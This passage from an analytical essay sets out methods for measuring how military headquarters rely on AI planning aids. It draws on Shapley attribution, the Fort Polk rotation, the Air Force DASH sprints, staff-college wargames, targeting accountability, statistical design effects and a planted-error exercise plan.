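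The valley plan also shows how a staff can rely on what an aid leaves out. None of the nine positions on the list is in the valley, which is why the main force is going there. A record that traced each listed position to the order would miss the most important finding, because the list has no entry for the valley. The absence is also ambiguous, since the aid may have searched the valley and found nothing, had no pictures of it, or been unable to detect positions under the trees.

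A researcher can test whether planners relied on the aid reporting nothing in the valley by adding a false position there and seeing whether the plan changes. It is better for the aid to return an explicit entry, such as "valley: pictures from 02:00, nothing found, wooded areas not covered", which officers can copy, question and trace like any other finding.

The last hard case is a reviewer who signs the order without reading it. The order depends on the list, since a different list would have led to a different order, but the reviewer would have signed either version. A researcher who scores the decision to sign would therefore rate the most careless person in the chain as relying on the aid least, and a staff full of such reviewers would appear independent of its software.

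It makes more sense to treat this reviewer as relying on colleagues, and to measure the order's dependence on the aid separately from the review. GovInsider's *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back* argues that "human review" can mean that reviewers see what matters, that they can properly verify it, or that their approval stays attached to what people eventually use. A provenance record helps with the last of these by tying the reviewer's signature to one version of the order. A researcher has to submit a bad version to learn whether the reviewer would stop it.

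### Dividing the credit

Comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise is enough when only one thing changes, but it works less well when the contributions of people and software overlap. Suppose the intelligence officer and the aid together place 90% of enemy units correctly, while the aid alone places 80% and the officer alone 70%. With neither, the staff would use yesterday's map, which is 50% correct. Removing the aid lowers accuracy by 20 points, and removing the officer lowers it by 10. But together they improve on yesterday's map by 40 points, so 10 points of the improvement are not attributed to either.

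The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides up the whole 40. It adds the participants one at a time in every possible order, and averages how much each one adds:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \left[v(\text{those before } i, \text{ and } i) - v(\text{those before } i)\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of participants and $v$ is the result that a given set of them would achieve. The aid adds 30 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 25. The officer adds 20 points if first and 10 if second, so the officer's share is 15.

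The same method applies to the two officers who both forwarded the list. The planner would still receive the list if either officer were removed, but the Shapley value gives each officer half the credit for getting it there.

The result changes once the plans officer counts as a participant. The list's error reaches the order only if the plans officer uses it and at least one of the other two has passed it on. Three people can join in six different sequences, and in four of them the plans officer completes the route. The plans officer's share is therefore 2/3, and the others get 1/6 each. This share is large because every route passes through the plans officer. It doesn't measure blame, since the plans officer may have had the least chance of spotting the error.

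If the researcher also counts the aid as a participant, the plans officer's share falls from 2/3 to 5/12. The aid also gets 5/12, and the other two officers get 1/12 each. Everyone's behavior is the same in both cases, so the shares differ only because the list of participants changed.

The calculation also needs a result for every possible combination of participants. Three officers and an aid form 16 combinations, and 20 participants form more than a million. Many combinations, such as a planning staff with no intelligence officer, would never occur. "Removing" an officer is also vague, since it could mean leaving the desk empty or bringing in an average replacement. The method treats every order of joining as equally likely, although the estimate always comes before the plan. It produces exact shares even for the kind of joint work that Cohen and colleagues call "teamness", where nobody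 can separate the contributions. It is probably worth using only for two or three participants whose combinations researchers have tested.

### Three orders at Fort Polk

In April 2026, the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division used AI tools in much of its planning during a training rotation at Fort Polk, Louisiana, against a unit that plays the enemy. Three captains on the brigade's staff described the experience for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

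The staff produced three complete brigade orders in roughly 23 hours each. This met an Army rule of thumb that a headquarters should use no more than a third of the planning time and leave the rest to its subordinate units. For one defensive operation, the lead plans officer talked through the concept on a headset for 20 minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. A transcription tool captured the discussion, and 30 minutes later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a correctly formatted first draft of the order.

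Such a transcript preserves part of the record that is normally lost when people pass on information by speaking. A researcher could compare it with the draft order to find everything in the draft that nobody in the room had said.

That comparison would have been useful, because the captains report several kinds of error over the planning cycle:

- incorrect unit designations
- inverted phase lines, the lines on a map that commanders use to coordinate an advance
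- names of control measures that sounded plausible but did not exist in the original order
- calculations of travel time that were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes.

Any of these could have led to friendly fire or a missed meeting between units if it had reached troops in a published order. According to the captains, the section chiefs caught them because they refused to treat AI output as validated.

This is good evidence that such errors occur and that experienced staff can find them. It can't reliably show how many they find, because an error that nobody caught would not appear in the account. The captains do not report how many errors or drafts there were, or compare the drafts with orders that people wrote unaided.

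A second reviewer could help estimate how many errors the first one missed. Suppose a section chief finds 20 errors in a set of drafts, and a colleague working separately finds 15, of which 12 are also on the chief's list. The colleague has found 60% of the chief's errors. If the colleague also found 60% of all errors, there are 15/0.6 = 25 in total. The two lists contain 23 different errors, so both reviewers missed about two. If the reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the true number is higher.

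Before brigades adopt AI, the captains want them to have a single authoritative version of each product, a version-control process, and "named validators by product class." For example, the intelligence officer might validate everything about enemy positions and the engineer everything about obstacles. The validator would be the agent that a provenance record has to name, and sections would no longer each assume that the other does the checking. But a validator's name doesn't show how well they did the check. Other officers might also stop checking once they know that a colleague is responsible for it.

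The account also doesn't establish which officers kept the AI's wording, or what they would have written without it. Much of the order's content came from people talking at a map, so the tool may have affected how fast the staff worked more than what they planned. Participants in the rotation wrote the account, and one of them was the brigade's innovation officer.

The brigade's personnel, intelligence, operations and logistics sections each built their own bots from large language models, according to *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026), the transcript of an interview with the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell. Bell said AI let the brigade issue a warning order, which gives subordinate units early notice, in under half an hour. The captains describe publishing one within an hour. Both could be right about different orders,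 and a time-stamped record would show whether they are.

The captains and the commander agree that the staff developed courses of action by hand. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) also reported Bell's explanation for this, that large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space. The planners therefore didn't adopt an AI's course of action, but they could still have relied on AI indirectly. They worked from the enemy's disposition, and the intelligence section had used its bot to process more than 25,000 drone reports in ten days. At a minute each, reading them would take about 42 hours a day, or five people working full shifts. So the planners' picture of the enemy probably depended on what the bot selected, and a plan drawn up entirely by people could have missed a threat that the bot left out.

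AI may also have shaped the plans without leaving any text in them. The brigade's executive officer had a tool generate awkward questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early, and brought them to a planning meeting. If a question led the staff to change the timing, they relied on the tool even though the order contained none of its words. Noting which question prompted each change would record this reliance, which a document history would not show.

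### What the public record shows about targeting

In targeting, an error that no reader catches can kill civilians, and the public record contains little about who checks for errors. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI in Washington on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists accountability, civilian protection and the erosion of human control over life-and-death decisions among its concerns. Oliverio (2026) reported the same day in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses had told Congress human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

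That warning concerns approval in general, and the notice does not identify any officer or section that checked a machine-supported target, or the evidence they used. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. None represented the Defense Department, which would hold the records of who checked which target.

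The military's public position is similarly general. According to the moderator of a Council on Foreign Relations panel, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has confirmed that the command uses AI in various ways but said that people make the final decisions to strike. That would be true whether or not commanders examined each target before approving a strike.

Common Dreams reports that Democrats in Congress, led by Representative Sara Jacobs, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the bombing of a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 175 people, most of them children. Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that US forces were responsible. The lawmakers asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified the target's accuracy. They also asked at what point human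 review takes place. Their letter does not establish that AI had any part in choosing the school.

A yes to the question about verification would not show what was checked or which data was used. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that militaries are bringing AI into decisions about which targets to choose, what force to use against them, and how much weight to give likely civilian harm. An analyst could confirm that a building stands at the listed coordinates without checking what it is now used for. If the analyst used the same old data as the aid, the check would add almost nothing.

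We also can't tell from the pace of the campaign whether checks were adequate. In May the Pentagon's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told the House Armed Services Committee that wider use of AI had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region. At the reported rate of about 340 targets a day, checking each target for ten minutes would take 57 hours, or roughly a day's work for eight people. A large headquarters could manage that if ten minutes is enough, but would find it much harder if a proper check takes two hours.

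In a joint statement in June, more than 200 rights groups and advocates called for an immediate halt to AI in the military's "kill chains" and argued that a "human in the loop" cannot prevent the lethal consequences (summarised in CounterVortex's *Rights groups call to end AI in warfare*). They may be right, but testing that claim would require knowing what the humans in the loop did.

Congress seems to know little about this. Leaders of the House Armed Services Committee told NOTUS that they had no clear picture of how the military was using AI in the war with Iran. An amendment that Ansari (2026) proposed in June would have required the Pentagon to report how it had integrated AI into the steps leading to its strikes in Iran. In November Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still setting out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI targeting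 and protections for civilians. Records of the source of each target and the evidence behind each check would answer many of these questions.

### Recording for research or for blame

Researchers can use the record to see how an error spread, but investigators can also use it to identify the people who let it through. Staff who expect to be blamed may change what they write down. An officer could ask a colleague about the aid's map in person instead of in chat, or retype the aid's text to remove any trace of the software. An officer might also tick "checked" for every estimate, since an empty box looks bad afterwards. The record would then show fewer uses of the aid and more checks than there really were.

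Blame can also fall on the wrong person. The validator's name is the easiest to find, but a validator who had five minutes and no independent evidence may have had no real chance of catching the error.

Still, when a strike kills civilians, a headquarters can't reasonably reserve its records for research. The captains of the 101st point out that the Pentagon's framework for responsible AI already requires systems to be traceable and humans to be accountable for their use. Expecting blame may also help, because officers might read a product more carefully if they know their name will be on it.

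Exercises are the best place to keep the two purposes apart. A researcher can replace names with codes, keep the key away from the chain of command, and agree beforehand that nobody will be disciplined for missing a planted error. During operations, investigators may be able to demand the records despite the researcher's promises, and officers should know this before they agree to take part. Automatic logs are preferable to self-reports during operations, though they don't record what people say aloud.

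To test whether accountability has improved its checking or only its paperwork, a headquarters can plant errors in estimates before and after it introduces named records. Suppose recorded checks rise from 60% of estimates to 95%. If staff also catch a larger share of the planted errors, they are probably checking more. If that share stays at 50%, the increase is mostly in paperwork.

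## Measuring a whole headquarters in exercises

If a headquarters catches half of the errors that a researcher plants in an exercise, that figure doesn't show where the other half got through. The intelligence section may have stopped checking, or someone on the night shift may have spotted an error and gone off duty without reporting it. To find out, the researcher has to measure the parts of the headquarters and the connections between them, as well as the final order.

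### Several teams under one commander

A headquarters differs from a large team in ways that affect how it relies on an aid. Its sections pass work to one another, and caveats can be lost at each handover. It runs around the clock, so at least two people share each important post. If the aid fails at 03:00 while the night intelligence officer is using it, the day officer will know only if someone mentions it at the shift change. Rank affects who feels able to question whom. Specialists such as liaison officers and the software company's engineers may join for a single operation, so the people who know the aid best can be the first to leave.

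Organisational psychologists call a headquarters a multiteam system, meaning two or more teams that have their own goals but depend on one another to achieve at least one shared goal. The intelligence section wants an accurate estimate, the plans section wants a workable plan by the deadline, and both want the operation to succeed. Delaying an estimate for an hour to check it helps the intelligence section be accurate but leaves the plans section less time to plan. Each section can therefore do well by its own standards while the headquarters does badly.

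| Level | What to measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Within a section | Trust in the aid for that section's task, agreement among members, knowledge of the aid's limits | Five intelligence officers rate the aid's maps |
| Between sections | Trust in another section's products, beliefs about who checks them, whether caveats survive the handover | Plans officers rate the intelligence estimate and name who checked it |
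| Whole headquarters | Errors in the signed order, time taken to replace a failing plan | Exercise controllers count the planted errors in the order |

Measuring each section separately can miss a failure that occurs when work passes between them. Suppose the intelligence section correctly marks 20 of 100 estimates as unconfirmed, and the plans section checks every estimate that arrives with such a mark. Both sections look careful. But if 15 of the marks are lost when someone copies the estimates into the planning software, the plans section will check only five of the 20 unconfirmed estimates.

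### What earlier assessments scored

Researchers tried to score headquarters long before staffs had AI aids. In the 1980s, two US defence agencies wanted to know how small a theatre headquarters could be and still work under nuclear attack. They first needed a way to tell an effective headquarters from an ineffective one, so a contractor developed the Headquarters Effectiveness Assessment Tool (HEAT). *A Headquarters Effectiveness Assessment Tool (HEAT) Evaluation of Headquarters Military Airlift Command* (Buettner, 1985) describes the method and its use in an exercise that year.

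HEAT treats a headquarters as a control system for keeping events within limits. The staff monitors the situation, works out what it means, develops options, predicts their results, chooses one and issues directions. Observers compare much of this with "ground truth", the actual state of the simulated battle. For example, they judge whether the staff's understanding was correct, good enough for the mission, or incorrect.

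The full version of HEAT has 141 measures, of which 135 diagnose particular steps. Only two count as true measures of effectiveness. One is the share of a plan's intended life when it is not in force, so a plan meant for 24 hours that the staff has to replace after 18 would score 25%. The other is how often the headquarters' control was excellent, adequate or inadequate. It leaves out the result of the fighting, because troops can win despite a poor plan.

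HEAT scores the number and variety of options a staff considers, since experience suggested that better decision processes produce more of them. This measure works poorly now that an aid can produce hundreds of options for one problem. A long list was a sign of effort when officers had to think of each option themselves, but with such an aid the count mostly reflects the software's output.

The US Army later commissioned its own system from the same contractor. Halpin (1996), in *The Army Command and Control Evaluation System (ACCES)*, reports that researchers used it at 17 division exercises and one corps exercise. Its measures included how long plans lasted and how complete the staff's assessments of friendly forces were. Commanders received these indicators rather than a pass or fail grade. Because there were few accepted standards for a good command system, Halpin argued for comparing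 a new system with a stable baseline from the old one.

That baseline was hard to build because the measures and the training of observers changed from version to version. Most of the figures also weren't ready until several days after an exercise. A study of AI aids would face both problems, and the aid might also change between exercises.

NATO's code of best practice for assessing command and control (revised edition, NATO 2002) gives advice on designing an assessment but isn't itself a scoring system. It distinguishes how well a component performs, how effective command and control is, and what the forces achieve. In the valley example, these are how fast the aid returns a map, whether the staff ends up with a correct picture of the enemy, and whether the main force gets through. The aid could return a map faster without improving either of the other two.

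### The Air Force's sprints

The best-known recent experiments are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The Air Force held three in Las Vegas in 2025, each about two weeks long. Software teams built AI tools for one part of battle management, and military operators tried them in simulated combat. DASH 3 was the trial in which an AI system's plans were rated 97% viable.

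| | Task | Speed | Number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Identify possible actions | Seven times faster with AI | Three times as many valid solutions | Machine errors on a par with human errors |
| DASH 2 | Match weapons to targets | Under 10 seconds for the software | 30 times as many | Accuracy on a par with people |
| DASH 3 | Build courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | More than people produced, but no ratio given | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |

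The DASH 1 figures come from Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*. The staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Accounts of DASH 2 differ on the size of the gains. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports the 30-fold increase in options, but Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team that led the experiment, said the machine produced ten options and the people three. He said the machine took about eight seconds and the people 16 minutes, a 120-fold difference. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* quotes Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, as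 saying the difference was 16-fold. The two officers may have been measuring different things, such as the software's running time and the time until a person had a usable answer.

The reports of hallucinations also concern DASH 2. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude said that the options "weren't necessarily completely viable" and gave the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor for cloudy weather. Such a plan ignores a relevant fact, and a busy officer could find that harder to spot than an invented fact. In Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Ohlund said the team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3.

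The 97% in DASH 3 was the best tool's score, and seven teams took part. If seven equally good tools each produced 40 options, and each option had a 90% chance of being viable, the best score would average about 96% by luck. The people were deliberately put under stress and given problems outside their usual training. They had to absorb about 20 pages of new material, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare (Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*). The tools were probably better than these people at these problems, but the gap would likely be smaller for planners doing familiar work.

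The 97% also describes the options that the software generated, not the ones that operators accepted, so it isn't a measure of reliance.

The published accounts of the Air Force's three DASH sprints contain no trust scores. Henley writes that trust in AI rose steadily during DASH 3, but the evidence given is participants' comments. One lieutenant began as a sceptic and came to trust the tool after finding it a good starting point. At DASH 2, the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected data on performance, workload and "teaming dynamics", which may have included trust.

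The same is true of two follow-up experiments in 2026. In May, operators used three tools in sequence, with the output of one feeding the next (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint to ensure mission*). Ohlund said afterwards that analysis was still under way and that early trends showed faster decisions (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*). In July, software gave operators and vendors immediate figures on how the decision process was going, according to Henley in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*.

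Trust would have been harder to measure in the May experiment because all the tools shared one screen design, whichever company's software was running. If an operator rated "the tool" at 3 out of 7 because the second program in the sequence kept choosing bad weapons, the score would apply to all three programs. A researcher would need to ask about each function by name.

The sprints also differed from normal staff work because developers often sat beside the operators. An operator who got a strange recommendation could ask the person who wrote the code about it, which deployed staff usually couldn't do. The sprints are therefore a good way to improve software but a poor guide to how people will check it once it is deployed.

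### Marine students who asked one another instead

Exercises at staff colleges come closer to planning in a headquarters. At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, a small number of students had access to a language model in four of the five planning exercises of 2024–25. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) draws on surveys of the students and usage rates from the vendor.

Students used the model most in the early stages, especially mission analysis. Later they often settled questions by talking to one another instead of using the model. Use also depended on the job. An artillery officer was more eager to ask the model about logistics or information planning than about artillery. In the final and largest exercise, more students worked in their own specialties and saw less need for the model.

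These usage rates don't measure trust. The artillery officer may have had the same opinion of the model in both jobs, but knew more about one job than the other and so could have caught mistakes in it more easily. The people who used the model most may have been the least able to check its answers.

Conversation can replace use of the tool, but it can also spread the tool's output, and the vendor's figures would miss this indirect reliance. If one student asks the model a question and reads the answer to seven colleagues, the log records one user, although eight people may rely on the answer.

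Students who kept using the model in later steps reported better answers. Chapa and Cantu suggest that these students got better results by persisting, but students who found the model useless may have stopped using it. If five students rate its answers 3 out of 7 and five rate them 6, the average is 4.5. If the first five then stop using it, the average rises to 6 without anyone changing their mind. Researchers should keep surveying people after they stop using an aid.

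### Nine turns at the Army staff college

On 12 November 2025, 32 officers at the US Army Command and General Staff College played a wargame with an AI agent. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* reports that two groups of 16 completed a combined nine turns in under three hours, while groups without AI completed one or two each in the same time. The article, written by two instructors and four students, reports this as a fivefold gain. If the two AI groups played separately, they averaged four and a half turns each, and the gain was smaller. The AI groups also found 40% more risks and possible developments than the groups without AI, a useful increase but much smaller than the increase in turns.

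The account describes both parts of appropriate reliance. Officers overruled the agent when it underestimated enemy missile salvoes, and they accepted its warning of a fuel shortage that the logistics planners had missed. But the account contains no trust scores and, like the 101st Airborne captains' account, doesn't give the number of errors.

The short time spent checking the agent's output is a reason for caution. Each turn, the agent returned 800 to 1,200 words, which take about three to five minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The officers met for 60 to 90 seconds to validate them. They may have read the text beforehand or divided it up, but the meeting alone was too short for a full check.

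The agent also decided what happened when the two sides fought. Officers could check some of its rulings against an independent standard, tables of missile hit probabilities. For the other results, a plan might have succeeded in the game because the agent misjudged the battle. An exercise that measures reliance on an aid needs a source of ground truth independent of that aid.

### "The machine said it was okay"

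In May 2025 the Army War College tested Donovan, Scale AI's generative AI system, with US Army North, the Army headquarters under US Northern Command. The college's *Issue Papers* describes the test as the first classified wargame about war plans at that level. The test mainly found weaknesses in the software. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports that Donovan guessed at figures such as movement times instead of calculating them, couldn't reason reliably about geography, and lost track of earlier work unless users managed its memory.

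In July, a team in a separate game for the Army's Pacific headquarters asked the Donovan software for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this about half an hour into the game, yet one still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, say the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

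This is more informative about reliance than a speed figure, because the observers knew that the output was wrong and saw the team build on it. But it is a single episode, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. A team might keep using a flawed plan from a respected colonel for just as long. To test this, a researcher could give several teams the same flawed plan and tell a random half that it came from a person.

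Donovan was using GPT-4o at the time, which is far behind current models, so the list of its weaknesses is out of date. The player's deference may still be relevant, because a better model would give teams fewer bad plans but also more reason to expect the next plan to be sound.

In a third exercise that month, Army strategists drew up a response to a Chinese cyberattack without considering Taiwan, and Donovan's output didn't mention it either. The facilitator noticed the omission only because they knew what earlier classes had included. Controllers can measure such omissions by listing beforehand what a good answer should cover.

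### Good results and heavy use

None of these exercises measured how often a staff used the aid's correct outputs and rejected its wrong ones. A staff's performance can't substitute for that measurement. Suppose two headquarters each receive 100 estimates from an aid, 80 of them correct. Headquarters A accepts them all, while Headquarters B corrects 15 of the 20 wrong estimates but replaces 15 correct ones with wrong ones. Both end up with 80 correct estimates, so their accuracy doesn't show how differently they relied on the aid.

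| | Headquarters A | Headquarters B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs used | 80 of 80 | 65 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Correct final estimates | 80 | 80 |

Staffs A and B have identical results. If a software update then reduces the aid's accuracy to 60% and both staffs carry on as before, A will get 60 estimates right and B about 79. An evaluator who had looked only at the first result would not have known that A was more vulnerable to a drop in the aid's accuracy.

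Usage doesn't distinguish A from B either, because both opened all 100 outputs. B's officers might even look like heavier users in the log, since they asked the aid follow-up questions about outputs they doubted.

### Why 120 officers can count as 25

Running such a study in several headquarters raises a statistical problem because people in the same headquarters tend to give similar answers. They use the same software, hear the same stories about it and serve under the same commander. Suppose a researcher surveys 20 people in each of six headquarters, 120 in all, and ICC(1), the share of the variation that lies between headquarters, is 0.2.

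The design effect measures how much information the overlap costs. For $m$ people per headquarters,

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1) \times \text{ICC} = 1 + 19 \times 0.2 = 4.8$$

For estimating average trust, the 120 answers give as much information as about 120/4.8 = 25 independent ones. If answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error of the average is 0.30 points, compared with 0.14 if all 120 answers were independent.

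Surveying more people in the same headquarters adds little information. With 200 people in each of six headquarters, the design effect is 40.8, so 1,200 answers carry about as much information as 29 independent ones. With an ICC of 0.2, six headquarters can never provide more information than 6/0.2 = 30 independent answers, however many people respond. Adding a seventh headquarters of 20 people would raise the effective sample size from 25 to 29, about the same gain as adding 1,080 people to the original six.

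The problem is worse when the researcher gives the aid to whole headquarters. If three receive it and three do not, the comparison has six units, however many people work in them. There are 20 ways to choose which three receive the aid. Even if the aid had no effect, every headquarters in one group would do better than every headquarters in the other in two of those 20, or 10% of the time. A test based on these choices could therefore never reach the usual 5% threshold. An ordinary t-test could, but only if the groups' averages differed by at least about 2.3 times the standard deviation among headquarters.

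Researchers can study some questions by comparing people within each headquarters, such as whether officers who check the aid's outputs trust it less than their colleagues do. This removes differences between headquarters from the comparison, although colleagues still influence one another.

### Getting more from a few headquarters

In a crossover design, each headquarters works once with the aid and once without it, and half of them start with the aid, so the researcher can compare each headquarters with itself. Suppose headquarters differ in the share of planted errors they catch, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, while each one varies by only 4 points from one exercise to the next. If three headquarters used the aid and three others did not, the difference between the groups would have to be about 24 points to be statistically significant. In a crossover with the same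 six, a difference of about 6 points would be enough.

The crossover needs twice as many exercises and two scenarios of similar difficulty. It also assumes that the first exercise doesn't affect the second. This assumption is fairly safe for planning speed if half the headquarters work in each order, which DASH 1 did not arrange. It is much less safe for trust, because a staff that has seen the aid route a convoy into a river will remember it in the second exercise.

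For some questions, a researcher can vary the software's outputs within one headquarters instead of comparing several headquarters. A battle manager at DASH 2 told DefenseScoop that the software often gave reasons for its rankings and that this made operators more confident. To test whether the reasons also made operators more accurate, a researcher could have the software show reasons with a random half of its outputs, including some that the researcher knows are wrong. One exercise could then provide hundreds of comparisons. The result would apply to the headquarters that took part, but others might respond differently.

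Smaller planning cells provide more units, since the same 120 officers could form 40 chains of three, each with an intelligence officer, a plans officer and a commander. If 20 chains received the aid, a difference of about 0.64 standard deviations between the groups would be significant, compared with 2.3 for the six headquarters. The design effect would be 1.4 if the ICC stayed at 0.2, though the ICC may well be higher among three people who talk all day.

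These chains would include two handovers and some difference in rank, but not shifts, competing sections or the chance of the same error arriving by two routes. Language models could simulate some of what is missing. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes the Army staff college using one as a virtual higher headquarters in its final exercise. In a study of reliance, the simulated headquarters should run on a different model from the aid, because otherwise both may miss the same mistake.

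The third choice is to study one headquarters in detail. This can show how an error passed through that headquarters and who might have stopped it, though not how headquarters behave in general. The account of the 101st Airborne's rotation was valuable for that sort of detail. A single headquarters also handles hundreds of outputs in a week, enough to estimate its own rates of checking and correction.

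The best choice depends on the question. Small cells work well for testing whether a feature such as displayed reasons changes checking. A crossover is better for finding out whether an aid speeds up a whole staff. A researcher who doesn't yet know where errors get through should start with one headquarters, because running 40 chains would be of little use if they tested the wrong handover. If different researchers used the same few measures each year, a sample of six headquarters a year could grow to 18 after three years, although Halpin's experience suggests that keeping the measures unchanged would be difficult.

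### A plan for one exercise

For example, a division headquarters might run a five-day exercise in which 60 staff, working in two shifts, use one aid to estimate enemy positions. The researcher would follow a single path from the aid's output to the intelligence estimate, then to the plan and the signed order.

Before the exercise, the researcher and the controllers choose 20 outputs to alter, four for each day. Some of the altered outputs show an enemy company in the wrong place, and others leave one out. The researcher and controllers also choose 20 correct outputs of similar difficulty for comparison, because a staff that rejected everything would catch every planted error. The controllers keep the list and correct any error that would ruin the training. Staff know that the exercise may contain planted errors, but not when, and the commander agrees that nobody will be punished for missing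 one.

| Instrument | When | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust scale about the aid, with separate questions about the intelligence estimate | Start and end | Whether attitudes changed, and whether planners trust their colleagues' product more than the software |
| Ten questions about the aid's limits, and "Who checks its maps?" | Start and end | Whether trust rests on correct beliefs, and whether each section leaves the check to the other |
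| One private trust rating, with the number of outputs checked | Every shift change | When trust changed, and whether it changed first among people who check |
| Logs and a provenance record | Throughout | Which outputs reached which products, and through whom |
| The 20 altered and 20 correct outputs | Eight a day | How often the staff corrects wrong outputs and rejects right ones |
| Observers at the shift change and the handover from intelligence to plans | Two sessions a day | Whether people pass on sources and doubts |
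| Three-minute interviews with a few randomly chosen readers | Soon after an estimate appears | Why nobody objected |
| Comparison with the simulated battle | After each order | Whether the staff's picture was correct, and how long the plan lasted |

The questionnaires would take each officer about 40 minutes over the five days. Observers and controllers would do most of the other work. The researcher should set up the list of planted errors so that controllers can mark each one on the day. This would avoid part of the delay Halpin described.

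Suppose the staff catches 12 of the 20 planted errors and uses 18 of the 20 correct outputs. The catch rate is 60%, with a margin of at least 21 points either way, which is too wide to rank this headquarters above one that caught 10. The margin could be wider because catching one error may make the staff more alert to the next.

Tracing each of the eight missed errors through the provenance record might show that six passed through the night shift. In this example, both shifts rate the aid at 5 out of 7, so the trust scale does not reveal a problem. But the night intelligence officers say the day planners check the maps, and the day planners say intelligence has already checked them. Observers at the morning handover never hear anyone mention a check. The commander could then make a named officer on each shift responsible for the check, and the controllers could plant a few more errors on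 the last night to see whether the change worked.

If the exercise director allows much less time, the parts to keep are the planted errors, the record of where those errors went, and the question about who checks. These would have been enough to find this gap, but evaluators would still need the trust ratings to learn whether the night officers skipped the check because they trusted the aid or because they thought it was someone else's job.
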